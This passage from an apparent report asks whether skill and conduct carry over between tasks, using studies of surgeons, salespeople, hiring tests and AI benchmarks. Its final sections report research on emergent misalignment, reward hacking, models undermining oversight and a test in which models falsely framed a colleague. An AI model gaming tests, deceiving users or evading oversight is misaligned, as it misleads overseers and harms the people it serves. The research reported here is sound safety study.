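The study shows that practice at one hospital carried over poorly to another, but it doesn't show that skill carried over poorly. A surgeon could be better than her colleagues at both hospitals and still do her best work at the one she knows. In some versions of the analysis, surgeons with high patient death rates across all their hospitals in one quarter tended to have worse results in the next, but that pattern disappeared once the researchers gave each hospital its own baseline.

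These results support the hospitals' rule of observing even experienced surgeons when they arrive. They also give the shop reason to be careful with a supplier's figures from other retailers. An agent that did well elsewhere may have had cleaner customer records, or staff who knew which of its questions to answer quickly.

### Surgeons who do fewer kinds of operation

Suppose one surgeon does 20 operations a year, all heart valve replacements, and another does 100, of which 40 are valve replacements. The second has more practice at the procedure, but the first is more specialised. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, separated the two effects using Medicare records of 695,987 patients and 25,152 surgeons. They measured specialisation as the share of a surgeon's operations that were of one kind, and adjusted for how many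 of that kind the surgeon did.

For six of the eight procedures studied, patients of the most specialised quarter of surgeons were less likely to die within 30 days than patients of the least specialised quarter. The relative reduction in risk ranged from 15% for bypass surgery to 46% for valve replacement. The absolute reduction was largest for repairs of a swollen abdominal artery, at 2.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 36 patients. The other two procedures, operations on the pancreas and the oesophagus, had too few patients for a clear result.

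Among surgeons who did the same number of valve replacements, those who also did a lot of other surgery had worse results. If skill carried over fully between operations, the other surgery would have counted as extra practice and their results should have been better. Switching between procedures may have reduced their concentration or dexterity. The best surgeons may also get to choose their work and choose to specialise. Sahni and colleagues make no claim about cause, and their records cover only patients in traditional Medicare.

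Switching between tasks may not harm an AI agent's performance. Handling refunds all morning doesn't normally change the model, so the agent should be no worse at closures in the afternoon, unless it stores lessons from the refunds in its memory and wrongly applies them to closures.

How specialised a surgeon looks depends on how finely researchers divide the procedures. Barnes Jewish Hospital's *Surgeon Specialization Affects Mortality* summarises a study of three years of the hospital's own patients, which grouped procedures at three levels of detail. It reports that, at the middle level, patients of more specialised surgeons had lower death rates, after adjusting for how much the surgeons operated. This is a hint that related operations share some skill and that the most useful class is broader than one exact procedure but narrower than all of surgery. But the study covers only one hospital,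 and testing three groupings makes it more likely that a result for one of them is luck.

A change of technique can matter even when the operation is the same. Surgeons can remove a cancerous prostate through one large cut (open surgery) or several small ones with a camera (laparoscopic surgery). *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) covers 4,702 patients of 29 laparoscopic surgeons. The estimated chance that the cancer would return within five years fell from 17% for a surgeon with 10 earlier laparoscopic operations to 9% for one with 750. Results were about 12 percentage points worse for surgeons who had previously done the operation openly than for those who had started with the laparoscopic method.

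This could be negative transfer, as with pilots who misread an unfamiliar instrument, because open surgeons rely on touch and a direct view, which the laparoscopic method takes away. But the surgeons who started with the laparoscopic method may also have been better trained in it, and 29 surgeons are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the open surgeons' experience was no reason to shorten their supervision.

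### Good salespeople as managers

Firms often promote people to jobs with more authority because they did well at different work. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle began as a joke that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. The researchers tested a more precise version, that firms promote people who excel in their current job over people who would make better managers.

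A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted to manager in a given month. The researchers judged the new managers by how employees' sales changed when they changed managers. Among those promoted, someone who had sold twice as much as another reduced each subordinate's sales by about 6%.

That negative relationship could be misleading, because it covers only people the firms promoted. Suppose selling and managing were unrelated skills, and a firm promoted anyone who was outstanding at either. Every weak seller among its new managers would be an outstanding manager, while the outstanding sellers would include both good and bad managers. Selling well would then appear to make people worse managers, even though it had no effect.

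The researchers therefore looked at borderline managers, who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many workers that month. Borderline managers from the top third in sales reduced their subordinates' sales by about 40% compared with the firm's average manager. Those from the bottom third raised them by about 85%, although that estimate is imprecise. The firms had evidently accepted weaker managers if they were top sellers. The result doesn't show that better sellers make worse managers across the whole workforce, because nobody knows how well the unpromoted workers would have managed.

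Past work that was more like the new job seemed to be a better guide. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to make better managers, although this evidence was weaker. Firms were less likely to promote these workers. Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing people purely for their potential as managers would have raised managers' average quality by 30%.

Firms may have had a sensible reason not to do this, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone else to sell. The shop doesn't need to reward its agent, so it loses nothing by ignoring the agent's success with refunds when it considers closures. But it could easily create the same statistical distortion by keeping records only for the decision classes it has permitted.

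### Tests that predict job performance

Employers also use short tests to predict how people will do in a whole job. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examines decades of research on how well each kind of test predicts job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Most of its estimates are well below those in Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary.

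| Selection method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | Revised, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

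Much of the revision concerns another selection effect. An employer can rate only the people it hired. If it hired the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among its staff would be 60% of the spread among applicants, and scores would correlate less strongly with performance among staff than among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust their figures upwards to correct for it. For general ability, the raw correlation behind the 1998 figure was 0.28. Correcting for inconsistency in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction then raised it to 0.51.

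Sackett and colleagues argue that the last step was a mistake. Most of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had hired on other grounds, such as an interview. Such hiring usually narrows the spread of test scores by less than 10%, so little adjustment is justified. Other researchers dispute this and think the new figure for general ability is too low, partly because it combines simple and complex jobs.

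On the revised figures, the best predictors were all specific to the job. Across 164 studies of knowledge tests, some of which used tests unrelated to the work, the average raw correlation was 0.22. It was 0.31 in the 59 studies whose tests covered knowledge the job required.

General ability still predicted performance to some extent in a wide range of jobs, almost as well as a work sample did. The work sample wasn't a much better guide because it is a short observation, while a supervisor's rating covers months of varied work and things that the sample leaves out, such as turning up on time. Experience before hiring predicted almost nothing. The 1998 figure for experience was for time in the current job, so the two aren't comparable. Someone with years of experience has had practice but may never have had their results checked, and the shop should ignore a count of unchecked decisions for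 the same reason.

The correlations behind these averages also vary between workplaces. For structured interviews, about one employer in ten should expect a correlation below 0.18.

In these studies, performance on one task best predicted performance on another when both tasks required the same knowledge, took place in the same setting and had been observed many times. Scores on 16 varied medical cases predicted scores on another 16 well, while a surgeon's practice at one hospital did little to improve her patients' outcomes at the next. For the shop, the first two conditions concern which decision classes to compare, and extra checking can't make up for a bad choice. Only studies of AI models can show whether they have a stronger general ability than people.

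### Honesty from one situation to another

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave almost 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal, apparently without being caught. For example, children might mark their own test with the answers in front of them or play with a puzzle that contained coins. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that the correlation between different tests of honesty averaged only about 0.23. Children were more consistent across similar situations, such as two tests that let them copy from an answer key. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depended mainly on the situation and was not a single trait.

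Roger Burton reanalysed their data in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). Using only the tests that had given consistent results, he found that one general factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation in children's scores. The children differed in general honesty, but most of the variation came from the particular test or from chance. As with diagnosis, averaging over several tests gives a more consistent measure. If single tests correlate at 0.23, the averages of two sets of nine tests would correlate at 0.73.

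The evidence on adults at work is less direct. Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict whether someone will be honest and dependable. The revised figure of 0.31 combines two large reviews with estimates of 0.44 and 0.18, and researchers who tried to explain the difference couldn't. These figures measure how well the tests predict overall job performance, which includes much besides honesty.

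Competence seems to be a poor predictor of good conduct. Sackett and colleagues cite an analysis by Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues (2014) in which general ability strongly predicted how well people did their tasks, but was almost unrelated to harmful behaviour at work, such as theft. If agents are similar, thousands of correct refunds don't show that the shop's agent will admit a mistake, so the shop has to test for that separately.

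It should also test conduct in more than one kind of work. Sadon and colleagues compared two models, one of which behaved well on refunds and the other with confidential information. These models resemble Hartshorne and May's children more than people with a fixed character.

Even so, a correlation of 0.23 can justify a strong reaction to misconduct. Suppose 10% of people cheat in any given situation. Someone who cheated in the first situation then has a 31% chance of cheating in the second, compared with 8% for someone who was honest. Seeing someone cheat once therefore triples the estimate, while seeing them act honestly lowers it only slightly. This difference arises because cheating is rare. If half of people cheated, both observations would change the estimate by the same amount.

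The children's figure may not apply to software. But if misconduct is rare among agents and carries over between kinds of work even this weakly, the shop should give bad conduct more weight than good. A false claim that a refund had gone through would be a good reason to review everything the agent is allowed to do, while honest handling of refunds would be a weak reason to let it close accounts.

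## Comparing AI models across benchmarks

A doctor's score on one medical case barely predicts her score on the next, but AI models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) usually do well on others. If models have a general ability, the online shop might be able to predict how its agent will handle account closures from how it handles everything else. Researchers have looked for one using methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

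### Testing for a general ability

Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of standardised benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Its share of the total variation measures how much of the table a single number per model can reproduce. With *K* benchmarks and a correlation of *r* between every pair, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. For 12 benchmarks, that is 8% if the scores are uncorrelated and 81% if *r* is 0.79. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

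*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used this approach for forecasting. It reduced models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few measures of capability, which rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that one component captured about half the variation in a larger collection of benchmarks. The next component was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models on this second component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

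Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers two explanations for the dominant component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so improving it helps with every task. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

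If the benchmarks all measure a single ability, high scores are a good reason to expect the shop's agent to handle a task no developer trained it for, such as applying the shop's odd rule about gift cards. The scores are a much weaker reason if the benchmarks measure many different abilities.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis, used a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, including banking and customer service. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

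Two other papers give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, but it took its scores from the same leaderboard operator, so it adds little independent support. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with signs of up to two further factors.

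Researchers disagree about how many abilities there are beyond the general one. Zhu mentions one analysis that found three factors and another that found eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the counting rule. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set.

### The effect of release dates

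Part of the correlation between benchmarks arises because researchers compare old models with new ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 but warned that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. GPT-2 XL would rank near the bottom on almost any test, but a shop choosing a model today isn't considering it.

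In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. After the trend over time was removed, the factor accounted for 60% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, down from 75%. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true drop could be zero.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. With only four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would give roughly 60%, so the drop may only reflect the small amount of data.

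### Ranking models and permitting one of them

Suppose the shop tests three models on refunds and account closures.

| Model | Refunds handled correctly | Closures handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 70% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.998, and the first component accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The shop could correctly pick model A as the best at closures from the refund scores alone. But A still gets one closure in ten wrong, which is five accounts a week.

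Correlation measures how models' scores move together, regardless of how high they are. If every model scored 40 points lower on closures, the correlation would still be 0.998, even though the best model would get half the closures wrong. So a strong general factor helps the shop choose between suppliers, but it can't justify permission for a class of decisions. A correlation near zero doesn't necessarily rule permission out either, as with the clinic whose doctors were all good at both treatments.

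The shop could estimate a new model's error rate on closures if it knew how other models performed on them. A straight line through the three results predicts that a new model with 97% on refunds would get about 85% on closures. Epoch AI does this with many more benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale. It fits a curve for each benchmark to convert a model's position on that scale into an expected score. Fitting such a curve requires scores from many models on the benchmark, and nobody has run dozens of models on this shop's closures.

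Even with that data, the prediction would be rough. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a method using three factors accounted for 81%. The typical error with the three-factor method was 0.43 standard deviations. The shop wants to know whether a model's error rate on closures is below 1%, but if models' scores on closures had a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with a predicted error rate of 5% could easily have a true rate of 9%.

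The test was also fairly generous, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three that imitate work. τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, stood apart from those three when Zhu grouped benchmarks by similarity. It resembles the shop's work more closely than most of the others, so the general pattern may be less reliable for the shop.

### Contaminated and faulty tests

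A model's benchmark score can be too high because its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. Krakauer points out that developers also optimise their models for the benchmarks they know, a feedback that has no equivalent in human intelligence testing. If all developers benefit similarly, the scores will be inflated but the ranking of models will stay the same. This seems to have happened in a price index Zhu cites, which is built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

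A leaderboard could therefore rank the best model first but still give a badly wrong idea of how often that model fails. Requests the shop has already settled are a better test, provided the supplier hasn't trained the model on them.

Mistakes in a benchmark can also make scores too low. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, agents' accuracy rose significantly. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. The shop would have the same problem if its employees misread the refund policy when they checked the agent's work.

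Benchmarks are also least informative at the level of performance the shop needs. When most models score above 90%, a benchmark no longer separates them well, and researchers move on to a harder one. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmarks that attract the most attention are those on which the best models do badly. Published results therefore concentrate on tasks that models often fail, but the shop wants to tell an agent that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time.

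### Where the general pattern breaks down

Some abilities lag well behind a model's overall score. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception, which the shop's agent would need to judge photographs of damaged goods. Overall accuracy rose from model to model, but accuracy on counting tasks stayed between 4.6% and 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colours. A shop that upgraded to the model with the higher overall score could therefore get worse decisions about whether a customer had received the wrong colour of shirt.

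*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is another exception. It compares ten models by their effects on users, which is closer to measuring conduct. For good effects, such as supporting a user's creativity, the median rank correlation across 26 benchmarks was 0.73. But on a financial benchmark, the models ranked in roughly the reverse of their usual order, with a correlation of −0.57. With only ten models, this could be chance, particularly as it was the most extreme of many results. For harmful effects, such as emotional dependence, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.90. A model that ranks well on one kind of harm therefore tends to rank well on others, but its rate of harm may still be unacceptable.

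*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a statistical method for finding such exceptions. Analysts split the variation in scores into differences between agents, differences between tasks, and an interaction, which measures how much particular agents do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. If the interaction is small, the best agent for refunds will usually also be the best for closures. If it is large, even the ranking of agents changes from task to task. This happened when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were compared on conduct, as each behaved better than the other in one kind of work.

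### Predicting success on individual cases

Averaging over many cases raises the correlations between benchmarks, as it does with doctors' scores. A model's average on one benchmark can therefore be a good predictor of its average on another, yet barely help predict whether it will get the next question right.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict a model's result on each question from what the question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. The researchers tested 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on the same scales.

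The scales help explain why models score so unevenly on tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues describe a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks of "reasoning". The benchmark where it scored 90.5% needs only basic arithmetic reasoning, well below the model's ability, while the one where it scored 13.3% often needs reasoning near or beyond the limit of its ability. The test where it scored 59.1% involved easier reasoning than the one where it scored 61.8%, but also required a lot of scientific knowledge.

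For each model, the researchers trained a separate predictor on the demand ratings and that model's own successes and failures. This is closer to the shop's problem than a comparison between models, because the model stays fixed. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor would give a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

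| Questions being predicted | Using demand ratings | Using a language model trained on the question text | Using only the model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The ratings kept much of their accuracy on unfamiliar material, but less for the reasoning models that most resemble current agents. Accuracy for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail.

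Suppose the shop's agent gets 10% of closures wrong, and employees review the 20% that a predictor with an accuracy of 0.75 scores as riskiest. If the risk scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the employees would see about half of the errors, and the remaining closures would have an error rate of about 6%. With an accuracy of 0.84, they would see about 65% of the errors, and the rate would be 4.4%. A predictor like this could help the shop decide which closures to check, but it couldn't bring the error rate among the rest below a 1% limit.

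Its probabilities are also too coarse for that purpose. On new benchmarks, they differed from observed success rates by about four percentage points on average. All the questions had text answers, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for an agent that looks up and changes accounts.

Zhou and colleagues measure a question's volume on a separate scale from its difficulty, because asking for ten simple sums and marking the answer wrong if any sum is wrong makes a test harder without requiring more mathematical ability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a one-step refund correctly 99% of the time and a ten-step closure about 90% of the time. This alone could explain Model A's results in the earlier example, even if the model is equally skilled at refunds and closures. If so, the shop could improve closures by checking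 the agent's work halfway through.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive computer security, applies a model from educational testing to AI agents. The model gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the agent's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The benchmark estimated these values from four attempts by every agent at each of 250 tasks. The strongest tier of agents had a 77% chance of success on the task of median difficulty, and the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance on 66 tasks. Under this formula, an agent with a 77% chance on the median task reaches 99% only on tasks at least 3.4 units easier. The formula gives each agent a single ability, so it can't represent an agent that is better at refunds than closures when other agents are better at closures.

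*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks from features of the task, the language model and the software around it. It can make predictions for an untested agent, as long as the agent's parts have appeared in other agents. The shop could use that prediction as a starting point when it replaces its model, much as it would use the records of similar classes in partial pooling.

### Simple questions asked repeatedly

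Models that contribute to research mathematics still fail at questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants to see whether a model that could answer one would answer the others, and do so every time.

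The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and in every family they found a right answer within a few attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is expected, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. Across the 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

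These figures don't measure how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Picture questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with picture questions than with text ones.

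The results are still evidence against assuming that an agent can do easy work because it can do hard work. A surgeon who can replace a heart valve can almost certainly count the instruments on the tray, but a model that makes hard decisions well may fail at simple ones, so the shop has to test those too. It should also test several wordings of each request, since an agent that answers one wording correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

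### The same models on two kinds of agent work

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on GAIA, where agents browse the web and work with files to answer questions. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

Over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which tests customer-service work, and hardly at all on GAIA, which tests open-ended research. Customer-service work has more structure, which may make consistent behaviour easier, although the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the software around the model. An organisation whose agents became more reliable at customer service would have been wrong to expect the same improvement in open-ended research.

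The agents' ability to identify their own mistakes also carried over poorly from one benchmark to another. On τ-bench, recent models had become better at giving higher confidence to tasks they got right than to those they got wrong. On GAIA, they hadn't noticeably improved, and some of the newest had become worse. If the shop lets its agent decide refunds alone above a certain confidence level, it therefore needs to test that cut-off again before using it for closures or any other class of decision.

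Most models still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but many were sensitive to wording. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan". Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. An agent that made no errors with one set of phrases may therefore make them with another, even within the same decision class, and switching to a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

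The counts of violations are approximate because a language model judged whether agents had broken rules. The most capable recent models had the fewest violations, and serious ones were rare. For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, so the shop can't assume that its agent will handle refunds well just because they seem simpler than closures.

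## Experiments: what training on one task does to behaviour on others

Models that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others, but that correlation doesn't show whether improving a model at refunds would also improve it at account closures. To find out, researchers train a model further on one kind of task and test it on others. This training can be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's many attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

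### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually helps with new mathematics problems, but its effect on other work varies. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models improved on unseen problems at every level from school arithmetic to competitions. They barely improved at code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. By contrast, in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9% to 24% with one training set and to 21% with another, but made the model worse at coding.

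One explanation is that training in one field draws out knowledge a model already has in another. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science all benefited from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly from direct training on those tasks. Models' original training data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model with four billion parameters. Training on any of four fields improved its mathematics, but it improved at logic and puzzles only when trained on them.

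The shop's rules are probably more like the logic puzzles. A model's training data includes a lot about refunds in general but nothing about how this shop treats gift-card balances, so practice at other tasks can't draw out knowledge of that rule.

Skills can also carry over between tasks that look unrelated. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on games. The model remained poor at the games, but its algebra score rose by 21.8% and its score on a set of cognitive tasks by 13.1%, perhaps because all of them involve satisfying several constraints at once. Someone who grouped decision classes by subject would have missed this connection.

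The training method matters too. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained only on mathematics kept a more even mix of other skills when they were trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning improved a few skills sharply and pushed others below their starting level. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems also got better at standard mathematics tests. The paper attributes this improvement to the reinforcement stage rather than the imitation stage before it.

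These experiments measure whether training on one task changes behaviour on others, not whether a good record on one task predicts a good record on another. A model could be excellent at both refunds and closures even if extra training on refunds did nothing for closures. The results are most useful to the shop when its supplier offers a version with extra training on refunds. The shop shouldn't expect that version to be better at closures, and should check that it isn't worse.

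### Skills lost in training

*When Domains Interact* describes a simple way to measure such losses. Researchers train a model on mathematics, record its accuracy, train it further on science and test its mathematics again. The effect of the science training is the second mathematics score minus the first. If the shop's agent got 92% of settled closures right before an update and 89% after it, the effect would be −3 percentage points, regardless of any change in its accuracy on refunds.

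An average can hide these losses, as it did for Milletarì and Kundu's model, which improved at banking support overall but scored lower on some tasks. Losses can also be temporary. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model in several stages to follow a set of written principles. Its scores for scientific knowledge and following instructions dropped after the first stage and had almost recovered by the last. A customer who tested the model after the first stage would have underestimated the finished version in both areas.

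None of these experiments compares two released versions of a commercial model, and a supplier may combine many kinds of training in one release. The shop therefore can't limit its retest to the affected classes, whereas an airline can limit a pilot's differences training to what differs between two aircraft.

### Insecure code and answers about everything else

In the best-known experiment on conduct, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention.

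The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were harmful or deceptive, compared with essentially none from the original model. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though nothing like this appeared in its training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they reworded the questions to resemble programming tasks, the rate rose to 65%.

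Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model learned from secure code. In the other, it learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone can't be enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learned from what the answer implied about whoever gave it, since a programmer who hides a flaw from a customer probably means harm, while one who supplies it for a lesson doesn't.

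The effect also differed between models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it beyond code. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct or incorrect advice. Training on incorrect advice in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money included robbing a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment.

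More recent experiments produced similar rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of questions outside those fields, respectively. Most answers were still acceptable even after this deliberate training, so a few good answers are weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Why misconduct spreads

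Wang and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found a feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. If car advice and political opinions depend on the same feature, training on one can change the other.

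*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the recovered model could become misaligned again. The apparent recovery had depended partly on the difference in length. The misalignment itself was real, and the researchers tested one model of moderate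 size, so their criticism applies more to claims about how quickly models recover than to the existence of the effect.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

Betley's model learned from examples that researchers had designed to be bad. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which a model can learn without anyone intending it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can reward this behaviour because graders are imperfect.

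MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about possible hacks, either in training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight, although training had not rewarded any of this.

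Anthropic then gave the misaligned models ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, with a task and tools to carry it out.

This is the most important result about conduct for the shop. Suppose the shop asks its agent 500 questions about honesty, and the agent always answers that it would never tell a customer that a failed refund had gone through. That record comes from conversation, so the shop also needs to see what the agent does when a payment fails, the customer is angry and the task is unfinished.

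### Attempts to reproduce it

Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The models often learned to hack, but broad misconduct was inconsistent. One test cast the model as a trading assistant that could gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. The table compares results on that test with results on Betley's general questions for the four runs in which models learned about the hacks from documents and then used them.

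| Model and training run | Misaligned answers to general questions | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% |

Each model's answers to the general questions would have barely helped predict how often it would frame a colleague. Identical training also produced rates of 65% and 39% in two runs of the same model, so two versions of an agent could behave differently even if their developer changed nothing on purpose. However, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack when its instructions described the hacks, and its behaviour on other tasks hardly got worse.

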